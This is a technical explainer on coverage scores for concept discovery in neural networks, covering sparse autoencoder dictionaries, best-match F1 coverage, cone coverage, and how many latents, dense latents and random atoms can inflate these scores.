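# Coverage as a measure of concept discovery, and why unstructured representations can score high on it

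## What coverage is and how it is computed

Coverage is a score for methods that try to find out which concepts a neural network has learned. A researcher lists concepts the network should know, runs the method, and measures how much of the list appears in the method's output. For a network trained on chess games, the list might include "a knight stands on f3" and "the player to move is in check". People tend to read a high score as evidence both that the network learned the concepts and that the method found them. Whether that interpretation is justified depends on how the score is computed.

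### Activations, concepts and dictionaries

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes a vector of numbers to the next. The vector at a chosen layer for a given input is called an activation. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies two small language models, one for chess and one for Othello. The activations it uses are vectors of 512 numbers, taken after the sixth of eight layers. The chess model's input was the text of games ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3"), which gives the moves but not the resulting positions, and the Othello model wasn't given the board either.

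Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a concept as a description, in terms people can understand, of some regularity that the model picked up in training. Because this definition assumes that learning took place, testing for learning requires a weaker notion, the reference concept. This is a labelled property that a researcher expects the method to recover, whether or not the network represents it.

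The obvious place to look for a concept is a single neuron. This mostly fails, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

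$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, the $\mathbf{f}_j$ are the concept directions, and the strengths $a_j$ are never negative and mostly zero. The number of directions $m$ is much larger than the number of dimensions.

A concept can be a direction, which is a fixed vector in the same space as the activations, or a detector, which is a function that takes an input and returns yes or no. The "board state properties" used by Karvonen and colleagues are detectors that map each board to 0 or 1. The difference matters because one kind of coverage compares detectors on real inputs, and the other compares directions without using any inputs.

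A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the directions without labels. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of latents $z_1, z_2, \dots$, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The vectors $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the atoms, and together they make up the dictionary. Each latent has one atom. The latent is a number that changes from input to input, whereas the atom stays put once training is over. Training pushes the rebuilt activation towards the original while keeping the number of active latents small. Some SAEs do this with a penalty on the size of the latents. Others simply keep the $k$ largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero (TopK), or keep $k$ per input on average over a batch (BatchTopK).

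L0 measures an SAE's density as the average number of latents active on one input. The expansion factor measures its size as the number of latents divided by the number of dimensions of the activation. The chess SAEs have 4,096 or 8,192 latents on 512 dimensions, so their expansion factors are 8 and 16. SAEs on ordinary language models are bigger. Korznikov and colleagues used an expansion factor of 32 on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for a total of 73,728 latents, and set L0 at values between 80 and 320.

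A concept bottleneck model (CBM) gets its directions from labels. This classifier first predicts a score for each labelled concept, then predicts the class from those scores alone. For an image of a bird, it would score concepts such as "curved beak" and "red feathers" before predicting the species. Each concept score comes from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the weights form a vector, so a trained CBM supplies one direction for each concept. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) trained CBMs on two image collections, using 168 human-annotated bird attributes for CUB and 3,545 machine-annotated concepts for ImageNet.

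### Why anyone wants such a score

Nobody has a complete list of what a network has learned to check a dictionary against. Researchers have therefore relied on quantities they can measure without labels, chiefly how well the SAE reconstructs the activations and how few latents it needs. But Rocchi and colleagues point out that many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so reconstruction error can't be used to tell which of them, if any, has meaningful atoms.

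Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while recovering almost none of the directions that make them up. They used artificial data, so they had the complete list of true directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, built each activation by adding up about 20 of them, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When every direction was equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained roughly 67% of the variance in the activations, which would normally pass for a decent reconstruction, but it recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them on the same data, so the failure is not inevitable, but the reconstruction figure alone would not have revealed it. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) therefore recommends separately reporting recovery against a specified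 reference, reconstruction, and whether the model's behaviour is preserved.

Coverage can be computed from a partial reference, which is all that is available for a real network. Board games are convenient because their rules determine the list of properties. In chess, 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 properties of the form "this piece stands on that square", and Othello gives 128. Karvonen and colleagues added strategic properties for chess, such as forks and pins. In other fields the list comes from existing labels. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studies networks that summarise satellite imagery and takes 159 classes, such as "cropland", from published maps.

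Any such list includes only what its makers thought of. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions, and Feldhus and Kopf make the same criticism of fixed concept lists in general, which can miss things a model has learned that nobody anticipated. A partial list can show that a dictionary lacks an expected concept, but not that the dictionary is complete.

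### Best-match coverage

The version that Karvonen and colleagues introduced treats concepts as detectors. It begins by turning each latent into an on/off classifier. Let $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ be the value of latent $i$ on an activation $\mathbf{x}$, let $f_i^{\max}$ be the largest value it takes anywhere in the dataset, and pick a fraction $t$ between 0 and 1. The classifier is

$$\phi_{i,t}(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(\mathbf{x}) > t\, f_i^{\max},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

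At $t=0$ the latent counts as "on" whenever it is active at all. At $t=0.5$ it has to exceed half its maximum.

The next step is to grade that classifier against a concept. Precision is the share of the inputs with the latent on that really have the concept. Recall is the share of the inputs with the concept on which the latent is on. A latent that switches on for one knight on f3 in a hundred, and for nothing else, has perfect precision and dreadful recall, and a latent that is always on has the reverse problem. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

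$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{inputs with both}}{\text{inputs with the latent on} + \text{inputs with the concept}} .$$

The F1 score equals 1 only for a perfect classifier, and because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it is low whenever either one is very low.

Coverage then takes, for each concept $g$ in the reference list $\mathcal{G}$, the best F1 that any latent achieves, and averages over the list:

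$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{t} \; \max_{i} \; F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

Anyone reimplementing the score has to choose between two versions of it. The printed formula uses the best threshold $t$ for each concept separately. The accompanying text describes computing coverage at each of $t = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$, with the same threshold for all concepts, and keeping the highest result. This second procedure gives a score equal to or lower than the first. Karvonen and colleagues report that the best threshold is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

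Coverage counts only the single best latent for each concept, so concepts that a dictionary has split across several latents score low. Suppose one latent responds to "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" and a dozen others respond to the same knight combined with other pieces. Each latent is active only when there is a white knight on f3, but it is inactive in most positions with that knight, so its F1 is low. Karvonen and colleagues also use a second score, board reconstruction, which pools all the latents with a precision of at least 0.95 for a property, so these latents do count toward it.

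The detectors in the formula don't have to come from an SAE. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) applies the same score directly to the hidden neurons of chess-playing language models to compare network designs.

### The calculation by hand

This example uses ten chess positions and three concepts. A knight stands on f3 in positions 1 to 4. The player to move is in check in positions 5 and 6. In the even-numbered positions, the player to move still has both bishops. An imaginary SAE has four latents. The table lists the positions where each latent is active, with its activation as a fraction of its maximum in brackets. The other columns give its F1 score against each concept, first at $t=0$ and then at $t=0.2$.

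| Latent | Active on | Knight on f3 | Check | Both bishops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (1.0), 2 (0.7), 3 (0.15) | 0.86 / 0.67 | 0 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.29 |
| 2 | 5 (1.0), 6 (0.9), 7 (0.15), 8 (0.15) | 0 / 0 | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.44 / 0.29 |
| 3 | 9 (1.0), 2 (0.8), 4 (0.6) | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0 / 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 4 | 7 (1.0), 9 (0.5) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Best | | 0.86 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

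For the top left entry, at $t=0$, latent 1 is on in three positions, the knight is on f3 in four, and both are true in three, so F1 is $2 \times 3 / (3+4) = 0.86$. Raising the threshold to 0.2 removes position 3, where the latent was only faintly active, and the score drops to $2 \times 2/(2+4) = 0.67$. For latent 2, however, the higher threshold removes two false alarms and leaves a perfect check detector.

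Averaging the bottom row gives a coverage of 0.67 at $t=0$ and 0.72 at $t=0.2$. No other threshold on the grid gives a higher average, so 0.72 is the score under the single sweep. If the definition is read as allowing a separate threshold for each concept, the score is $(0.86 + 1.00 + 0.50)/3 = 0.79$.

The best latent for the bishop pair is active on three positions, one of them wrongly, and misses three of the five positions where it should be active. It is a poor detector, yet it adds 0.50 to the sum, half of what a perfect detector would add.

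### Cone coverage

Rocchi and colleagues compute coverage from directions. The reference is a trained CBM with concept directions $\mathbf{v}_1, \mathbf{v}_2, \dots$, and the thing to test is an SAE dictionary with atoms $\mathbf{d}_1, \mathbf{d}_2, \dots$. For each concept direction they look for a recipe, a set of weights $\alpha_j$ that rebuilds the direction from the atoms:

$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}_i^{*} = \underset{\boldsymbol{\alpha} \ge 0}{\arg\min}\; \Big\| \mathbf{v}_i - \sum_j \alpha_j \mathbf{d}_j \Big\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_j .$$

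The first term is ordinary least squares. The second is an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, which favours combinations of few atoms with small weights. The weights must be nonnegative, like the latents in an SAE, because an SAE only adds atoms. Nonnegative combinations of atoms form a cone with its tip at the origin, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also notes that an SAE's reconstructions lie in such a cone.

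Coverage is the squared length of everything rebuilt, divided by the squared length of everything there was to rebuild:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{\sum_i \big\| \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{*} \mathbf{d}_j \big\|_2^2}{\sum_i \| \mathbf{v}_i \|_2^2} .$$

Rocchi and colleagues prove that with $\lambda = 0$ this equals one minus the share of squared length left over after the best possible reconstruction, so the score is 1 exactly when every concept direction lies inside the cone. With a positive $\lambda$, coverage is one minus the minimised expression, summed over concepts and divided by their total squared length. The penalty therefore lowers the score slightly when a dictionary can rebuild a direction only with large weights. Longer concept directions also count for more, because the formula adds up squared lengths before dividing. A direction twice as long as another has four times the weight, whereas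 the average in best-match coverage does not weight directions by length.

The cone of a set of atoms can contain a concept direction even when no atom points near it. For example, let the concept direction be $(1, 0)$, or due east, and ignore the penalty. A single atom pointing 60 degrees north of east rebuilds a quarter of the squared length, so coverage is 0.25. If we add a second atom pointing 60 degrees south of east, the two sum to exactly $(1, 0)$ and coverage rises to 1. Rocchi and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that full coverage is possible with no atom aligned with the concept.

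The formula for cone coverage contains no inputs, so two dictionaries with the same atoms get the same score even if one encoder activates its latents on entirely the wrong images. Best-match coverage has the opposite limitation because it depends only on when latents are active, not on where their atoms point.

### Two simpler relatives

One can drop the averaging and just count the concepts that pass a threshold. Benson and colleagues do this with a measure called AUROC, the probability that a latent is more active on a randomly chosen pixel of the class than on a randomly chosen pixel outside it (ties count half). A useless latent scores 0.5. They also "fold" the measure, replacing any value $A$ below 0.5 by $1-A$, so that a latent which reliably goes quiet on water counts as a water detector. The score is the number of classes for which at least one latent reaches a chosen level $\tau$:

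$$\mathrm{UCov}_\tau = \Big| \big\{ c : \max_j \mathrm{AUROC}^{\pm}(z_j; c) \ge \tau \big\} \Big| .$$

A count gives no credit for near misses, which avoids the bishop problem in the toy example, but it depends heavily on the threshold $\tau$. One trained BatchTopK SAE covered 140 of the 159 map classes at $\tau = 0.60$ and 116 at $\tau = 0.65$. A high count also does not mean that each class has its own latent. The raw satellite embeddings covered 151 of the 159 classes at $\tau = 0.60$ with only 64 dimensions, which means many dimensions must have covered several classes each.

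The other relative keeps the directions and drops the recipes. For each concept direction one takes the highest cosine similarity with any atom, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle:

$$\mathrm{Recovery}(\mathbf{f}_i) = \max_j \frac{\langle \mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{d}_j \rangle}{\|\mathbf{f}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|} .$$

Korznikov and colleagues used this measure on the artificial data when they found that 3 of 3,200 directions had a cosine above 0.8. It is stricter than cone coverage. An atom with a cosine of at least 0.8 rebuilds at least 0.64 of a direction's squared length by itself (again with no penalty), so a high cosine guarantees a fair amount of cone coverage. Full cone coverage doesn't guarantee a high cosine, because the two atoms at 60 degrees give full coverage with a best cosine of 0.5.

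### All of them are forms of recall

These four scores compare different things, but each checks whether every concept on the reference list was found, so all four are forms of recall. This is true of best-match coverage even though it uses F1. F1 includes precision over inputs, which penalizes a latent for being on in the wrong positions, but the score does not include precision over latents, so latents that match no concept don't lower it. In the toy example, latent 4 matches nothing, and the score stays at 0.72 whether we delete it or add a thousand copies of it.

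Cone coverage has the same property. Rocchi and colleagues prove that if some subset of the atoms can reconstruct every concept direction, coverage is 1 regardless of the other atoms. Adding an atom or latent can raise any of these scores but never lower them.

Coverage deliberately does not penalise latents that match nothing on the reference list. The list is partial, so such a latent may still stand for something real that nobody wrote down, and a penalty would lower a method's score for discovering more than the researchers already knew. The drawback is that the score cannot distinguish a latent for a real but unlisted concept from junk. Benson and colleagues note that a latent that aligns with no group may represent a concept missing from their maps, or nothing that a reader would name.

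Other scores start from each atom or latent rather than from each concept. Rocchi and colleagues also compute each atom's highest correlation with any concept direction and average over atoms, so unmatched atoms lower the score. Benson and colleagues count how many concept groups each latent aligns with, which measures how specific the latents are. Neither score is coverage, and a dictionary can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other.

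### From "covered" to "learned and found"

A coverage score shows only that, for each concept on the list, there is a latent whose activity tracks the label to some degree, or a sum of atoms that comes close to the concept's direction. Coverage is interesting because it is used to infer that the network learned these concepts and the method found them. That inference needs a further premise, that the score would have been clearly lower if the network had not learned the concepts or the method had not found them. The formulas do not guarantee this premise, and it can fail in three places.

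The first is the dictionary. Its atoms may be arbitrary, untrained directions even if the network has learned a great deal. If such atoms still cover the list, the score is not evidence that the method found anything. Rocchi and colleagues compared trained SAEs with randomly initialised ones, and the random ones had higher cone coverage in all six settings.

The network can also lack learned structure, as it does when its weights are random. An SAE properly trained on such a network's activations still learns something real about them, but what it learns reflects only the input text and the network's architecture. In the chess experiments of Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE trained on a random network reached a best-match coverage of 0.11, against 0.48 for the trained network. The 0.11 is an average over concepts whose individual scores differ widely.

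The concept labels are the third possible source of problems, and the easiest to overlook. A label may hold for so many inputs that almost any latent fits it fairly well, or it may follow from a surface feature of the input, such as how far the game has progressed. In the geometric case, the "concept directions" might come from a CBM trained without labels. Matching such labels or directions means little, even if the dictionary and the network are good.

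Each of these needs its own comparison, because removing the structure from one leaves it intact in the other two. For example, testing a random dictionary on a trained network doesn't show how a trained dictionary would score on a random network.

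## How best-match scores rise with many latents and with diffuse ones

Best-match coverage can be well above zero even when the latents are unrelated to the concepts, for two main reasons. First, the score keeps only the best match for each concept, and the best of thousands of unrelated latents can do fairly well on a rare one. Second, if a concept is common, F1 gives partial credit to any latent that is on most of the time. One can calculate the size of both effects from the formula.

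### The best of many tries

Suppose a concept holds for 10 of 1,000 inputs, and each of a dictionary's 50,000 latents fires on 10 inputs picked at random. Since the concept and each latent cover 10 inputs, F1 is the number of inputs they share divided by 10. On average, a latent shares $10 \times 10 / 1000 = 0.1$ inputs with the concept, so its expected F1 is 0.01.

The chance that a latent shares exactly $k$ inputs with the concept is

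$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\binom{990}{10-k} \Big/ \binom{1000}{10}.$$

| Shared inputs | F1 | Probability for one latent | Expected number among 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.904 | 45,200 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.092 | 4,600 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.0038 | 190 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.00008 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.000001 | 0.05 |

Any particular latent is very unlikely to have an overlap of three, but with 50,000 latents there is a 98% chance that at least one does. The best F1 is therefore about 0.30, thirty times the expected F1 of a single latent. If we then run the best-scoring latent on 1,000 new inputs, its expected F1 is 0.01 again.

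The best score grows slowly with the number of latents. In this example it averages 0.12 for 50 latents, 0.19 for 500, 0.23 for 5,000, 0.30 for 50,000 and 0.34 for 500,000. Most of the inflation is already present in small dictionaries, since 500 latents average more than half the score of 500,000.

Averaging over many concepts doesn't remove the inflation, because each concept is still scored by its own best-matching latent. With a hundred such concepts, coverage would still be about 0.30, as it would with a different random dictionary. The inflated score is therefore quite reproducible, so small error bars across training runs don't rule it out.

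More data lowers the best score reached by chance. With 100,000 inputs and the same firing rates, the concept holds for 1,000 inputs, and the best of the 50,000 latents scores only about 0.025. High chance scores are mostly a problem for concepts with few positive examples.

In their board-game experiments, Karvonen and colleagues took the best score for each concept from up to 81,920 combinations of latent and threshold. These combinations are not independent, since raising a latent's threshold only removes inputs from its set, and latents overlap with each other. But they chose the best combination and scored it on the same data. For their other score, board reconstruction, they chose latents on 1,000 games and scored them on another 1,000.

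They also found that SAEs with 8,192 latents had higher coverage than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity. They took this as a sign that coverage detects real improvements that the older measures miss. That may be right, but choosing the best match from more latents also raises the score. In the worked example, going from 4,096 to 8,192 latents adds about 0.02 even though the latents are no better. Separating the two explanations would require the score of an SAE without learned structure at each size, and they give only one random-network figure per game.

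Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They fed photographs with human labels for 312 bird attributes (CUB) and 80 kinds of object (COCO) through two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They then computed the best-match F1 of an SAE with random weights at sizes from 128 to 4,096 latents. The score rose steadily with size for both datasets and both models. It also rose when they combined up to three latents to match a concept, which likewise allows more tries. Trained SAEs still scored clearly higher, and Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score before they compare sizes.

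Greater density is an unlikely explanation for this rise. The SAE kept 32 latents active per image at every size, so the average latent was on for 25% of images in the smallest dictionary and for 0.8% in the largest. (A few latents may have stayed on for most images at any size.)

Unlike the coin-flip latents in the worked example, an untrained latent in this experiment computes a weighted sum of real activations. If those activations contain information about belly colour, some of the 4,096 random weightings will pick up a little of it, including on new images. Held-out data therefore removes matches that occur only by chance in the sample, but not those that occur because a random weighting happens to pick up the concept. Korznikov and colleagues similarly attribute the good probing results of SAEs with frozen random parts to the size of the dictionary.

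Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, for instance from a solid belly to a striped one, while keeping the rest of the picture, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as they should. For untrained SAEs, the response was close to zero. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representation of the birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, even after subtracting the untrained score, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. So at least some of the better matches in the larger dictionaries were not better detectors of the attribute.

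### Latents that are on most of the time

Now suppose a latent fires on a share $q$ of inputs, whatever they contain, and a concept holds for a share $p$ of them (its base rate). Among the inputs where the latent fires, a share $p$ has the concept, so its precision is $p$. Among the inputs with the concept, the latent fires on a share $q$, so its recall is $q$. Therefore

$$F_1 \approx \frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

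This always rises with $q$. A useless latent does best when it never switches off, and then it scores $2p/(1+p)$.

| Share of inputs where the latent is on | Concept on 50% | Concept on 25% | Concept on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

An always-on latent gets two thirds of the maximum score for a concept that holds half the time, but almost none of it for a concept that holds 1% of the time.

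In the ten chess positions of the previous section, the best latent for the bishop pair scored 0.50. The pair is present in five of the ten positions, so an always-on latent would score 0.67 and become the best match. Adding this uninformative latent to the dictionary would raise coverage from 0.72 to 0.78.

Searching over thresholds inflates the scores slightly more. A useless latent has its highest F1 at its lowest threshold, where it is on most often, and the search will select that threshold. In the board games, low thresholds usually gave the best F1. We would expect this from diffuse latents, but also from good detectors whose activation varies in strength, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two.

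Choosing the best of many latents also raises the score when the latents are dense, though by less than it does for rare concepts. If the concept holds for 250 of the 1,000 inputs and each latent fires on 500, a single latent has an expected score of 0.33 and the best of 50,000 scores about 0.41. The gain is 0.08, compared with 0.29 in the first example.

Trained dictionaries contain latents this dense. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) searched a small language model for latents that predict the sentiment of a text, using a statistical test that compares each latent with a synthetic decoy. The top-ranked latent fired on 74% of inputs, and most of the other leading latents fired on at least 26%. If half the texts are positive, a latent that fires at random on 74% of all texts has an F1 of 0.60. The top-ranked latent is probably of some use, since it beat its decoy, but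 an F1 of 0.60 would not show that.

Higher density inflates the scores of bad matches with common concepts, but it does not always raise scores, as the last column of the table shows. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions and graded each latent by its F1 against the true feature it correlated with best. For most SAE designs, F1 peaked clearly at some L0 and fell beyond it. This is expected when latents really detect fairly rare features, because extra firing lowers their precision and they have little recall left to gain.

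### Othello and chess compared

This affects how to read the published board-game scores, because the two games have very different base rates. Othello starts with four discs and each move adds one, so the board holds about 34 discs on average over a full game. Each disc makes one of the 128 square-and-colour properties true, so the average property holds in about 34/128 of positions, or roughly a quarter. An always-on latent scores about 0.42 on a property with a base rate of exactly 34/128.

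This figure is an estimate from the rules of the game, not a measurement. The average over all 128 properties must be somewhat lower, because base rates differ between squares and $2p/(1+p)$ flattens out as $p$ grows.

Karvonen and colleagues report an Othello coverage of 0.27 for SAEs on a network with random weights and 0.52 for SAEs on the trained one. Because 0.27 is below 0.42, the random-network SAE evidently had no latent that was always on. But latents that fire on about 27% of positions, without any relation to the board, would be enough to explain 0.27, because the chance formula gives an F1 of exactly $p$ when $q$ equals $p$.

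The trained network's score of 0.52 is higher than any latent could get from density alone, so some of the association must be real. But that score is only about 0.10 above an always-on latent's, a much smaller gap than the 0.25 between the two published figures.

In chess there are at most 32 pieces and 768 properties, so the average base rate is at most 0.042 and an always-on latent scores at most 0.08. The true value should be lower, since Karvonen and colleagues do not count pieces on their starting squares. The trained network's chess coverage of 0.48 is slightly lower than the Othello score, but it is much better evidence because density can account for so little of it.

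Some of the strategic properties in chess are common. One is "can check", which holds if the player to move could give check with the next move. On the network with random weights, the best latent for this property scored 0.52, while a linear probe, a classifier trained on labeled activations, reached an F1 of only 0.19. For "ambiguous moves", which holds when the notation has to specify which of two pieces is moving, the best latent scored 0.52 and the probe 0.13.

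Density would explain the seemingly odd result that an unsupervised latent beats a classifier trained for the job. A classifier that can't tell the two cases apart will mostly give the more common answer, which is "no" if the property holds less than half the time, and so get a low F1. Best-match coverage can instead use a latent that mostly answers "yes". An always-on latent reaches an F1 of 0.52 if the base rate is 35%. That rate sounds plausible for both properties, but Karvonen and colleagues do not give the base rates, so this explanation remains a guess. A link with how far the game has progressed could also contribute.

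The best latent for "can check" scored 0.52 on the untrained network and 0.54 on the trained one, while the probe's score rose from 0.19 to 0.93. The network had clearly learned a lot about checks, but coverage hardly changed.

### Scores that resist one effect or the other

The best cosine between a concept direction and any atom doesn't depend on when latents fire, so density cannot inflate it. Selection can, but only a little when there are many dimensions. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of $m$ such values is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above zero, so

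$$\text{best cosine by chance} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}} .$$

The formula gives 0.10 for the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, which have 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, and 0.40 for their artificial data, which has 3,200 atoms in 100 dimensions. It slightly overestimates at these sizes, and the typical values are closer to 0.09 and 0.34.

Because of the logarithm, doubling the chance cosine requires raising the number of atoms to the fourth power. In 100 dimensions, it would take more than $10^{20}$ random atoms to have a decent chance of reaching the 0.8 threshold that Korznikov and colleagues use. So the three directions out of 3,200 that their BatchTopK SAE recovered were presumably real recoveries, though three is very few. A cosine of 0.35 on the same data would not be evidence of recovery, because random atoms could reach it by chance.

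Real dictionaries also provide some evidence that chance does not dominate this measure. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random initialization, and measured each latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in the other SAE. The average fell as the number of latents grew, whereas it should have risen if chance dominated.

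The drawback of this resistance is that the cosine does not fall when latents fire too often. In Chanin's synthetic experiments, the match between atoms and true directions stayed high at values of L0 where F1 had already declined.

Pearson correlation is one way to keep comparing activity with labels. It subtracts each variable's average first, so a latent that fires independently of the concept has an expected correlation of zero, whatever its density. It does not correct for selecting the best match from many latents. The latent in the first example that matched by chance, with three shared inputs out of ten, still has a correlation of 0.29.

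Benson and colleagues count covered map classes using AUROC. An always-on latent gets an AUROC of only 0.5, so this measure also ignores density that is unrelated to the concept. But it can give a high score to a latent that is merely broad. Suppose an "orchard" class covers 1% of the map, and a "land" latent is on for half of all pixels, including every orchard pixel. The latent has an AUROC of 0.75 for orchards, well over the study's thresholds of 0.60 and 0.65, although its F1 is 0.04. Selecting the best of many latents can also inflate AUROC. The lucky latent from the first example has an AUROC of 0.646, which would count as covered at 0.60 but not at 0.65. Chance scores this high would be much rarer with many pixels per class.

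### Tests with missing and extra labels

Researchers who explain single neurons in words have a similar choice of metric. An explanation such as "dogs" gives each input a yes-or-no label, and the metric compares these labels with the neuron's activity. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran two sanity checks on 18 such metrics. Both checks start with the correct labels for a neuron and corrupt them.

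The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow, like "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding new ones to random inputs. This imitates an explanation that is too broad, like "animal" for a neuron that responds to dogs. A sensible metric should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues required it to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They ran the tests on real neurons and other units from eight vision and language settings, and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.

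Five metrics passed every test: F1, IoU (the number of inputs with both the neuron active and the label present, divided by the number with either), Pearson correlation, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), and the cosine between the neuron's activity and the labels. This cosine is computed across inputs and doesn't involve the directions of atoms.

The first two columns of figures below are their results for real neurons, and the other two are calculated from the definitions. The diffuse latent is on for 90% of inputs whether or not the concept is present, and the concept has a base rate of 25%. The lucky latent is the highest-scoring one from the first example.

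| Metric | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Diffuse latent | Lucky latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Cosine with labels | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| AUROC of the latent as a detector | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Precision of the latent as a detector | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
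| Recall of the latent as a detector | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The last two rows use the terms of Oikarinen and colleagues, who treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the explanation as the prediction. Their "recall" is therefore the latent's precision as a detector, and their "precision" is its recall. One measures their "recall" by showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether the explanation fits. "Animal" gets a perfect score on this measure for a neuron that responds only to pets. The score never fell in the extra-labels test, because extra labels on other inputs can't make the explanation fit worse on the ones that activate the neuron most.

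Most of the other failures come from rare concepts. For example, if a concept holds for one input in 1,000, deleting half its labels changes accuracy by 0.0005, which is less than the required drop. By contrast, F1 for a perfectly matched neuron falls from 1 to 0.67 in either test, however rare the concept.

F1 equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so the two always rank matches in the same order and IoU does not independently confirm F1. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons whose correct concept they knew and measured how well each metric ranked correct explanations above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, while F1 and IoU both scored 0.81 and the metric they call "recall" scored 0.67.

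So the F1 in best-match coverage is a reasonable way to grade one latent against one concept. But the tests examine one given pair at a time, so they don't account for the selection that happens when the score picks the winning pair out of thousands. The lucky latent passes them even though its match is pure noise. Deleting half of the concept's ten labels lowers its F1 from 0.30 to about 0.20, and doubling the labels also lowers it to about 0.20. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient, and separately advise against evaluating an explanation on the data that produced it.

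Diffuse latents go undetected for a different reason. The tests start with explanations that are correct or at least good. When a latent is always on and the concept has a base rate of 25%, the extra-labels test raises F1 from 0.40 to 0.67, whereas it would lower the score of a real match.

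## Why random directions can rebuild almost any concept direction

Cone coverage ignores when latents fire, so lucky overlaps and diffuse latents can't inflate it. But the score depends heavily on how widely the atoms are spread. If they point in enough different directions, their sums reach every direction, including ones unrelated to what the atoms stand for. The geometry is easiest to see without the L1 penalty, so we leave out the penalty for now.

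### Two dictionaries in the plane

Three atoms of length 1, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, can exactly rebuild any direction in the plane with non-negative weights. Each direction either lies along one atom or falls between two neighbouring atoms, in which case it is a weighted sum of those two. For a direction at 40 degrees, the weights are 1.14 on the first atom and 0.74 on the second. Coverage is therefore 1 for every list of concept directions in the plane, and it stays at 1 if we turn the three atoms together by any angle.

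With only two atoms, at −10 and 10 degrees, the non-negative sums fill a wedge 20 degrees wide. For a concept at 90 degrees, the best recipe uses only the nearer atom, which is 80 degrees away. This rebuilds $\cos^2 80^\circ$ of the concept's squared length, so coverage is about 0.03. For a concept at 180 degrees, the best recipe uses no atoms, so coverage is 0.

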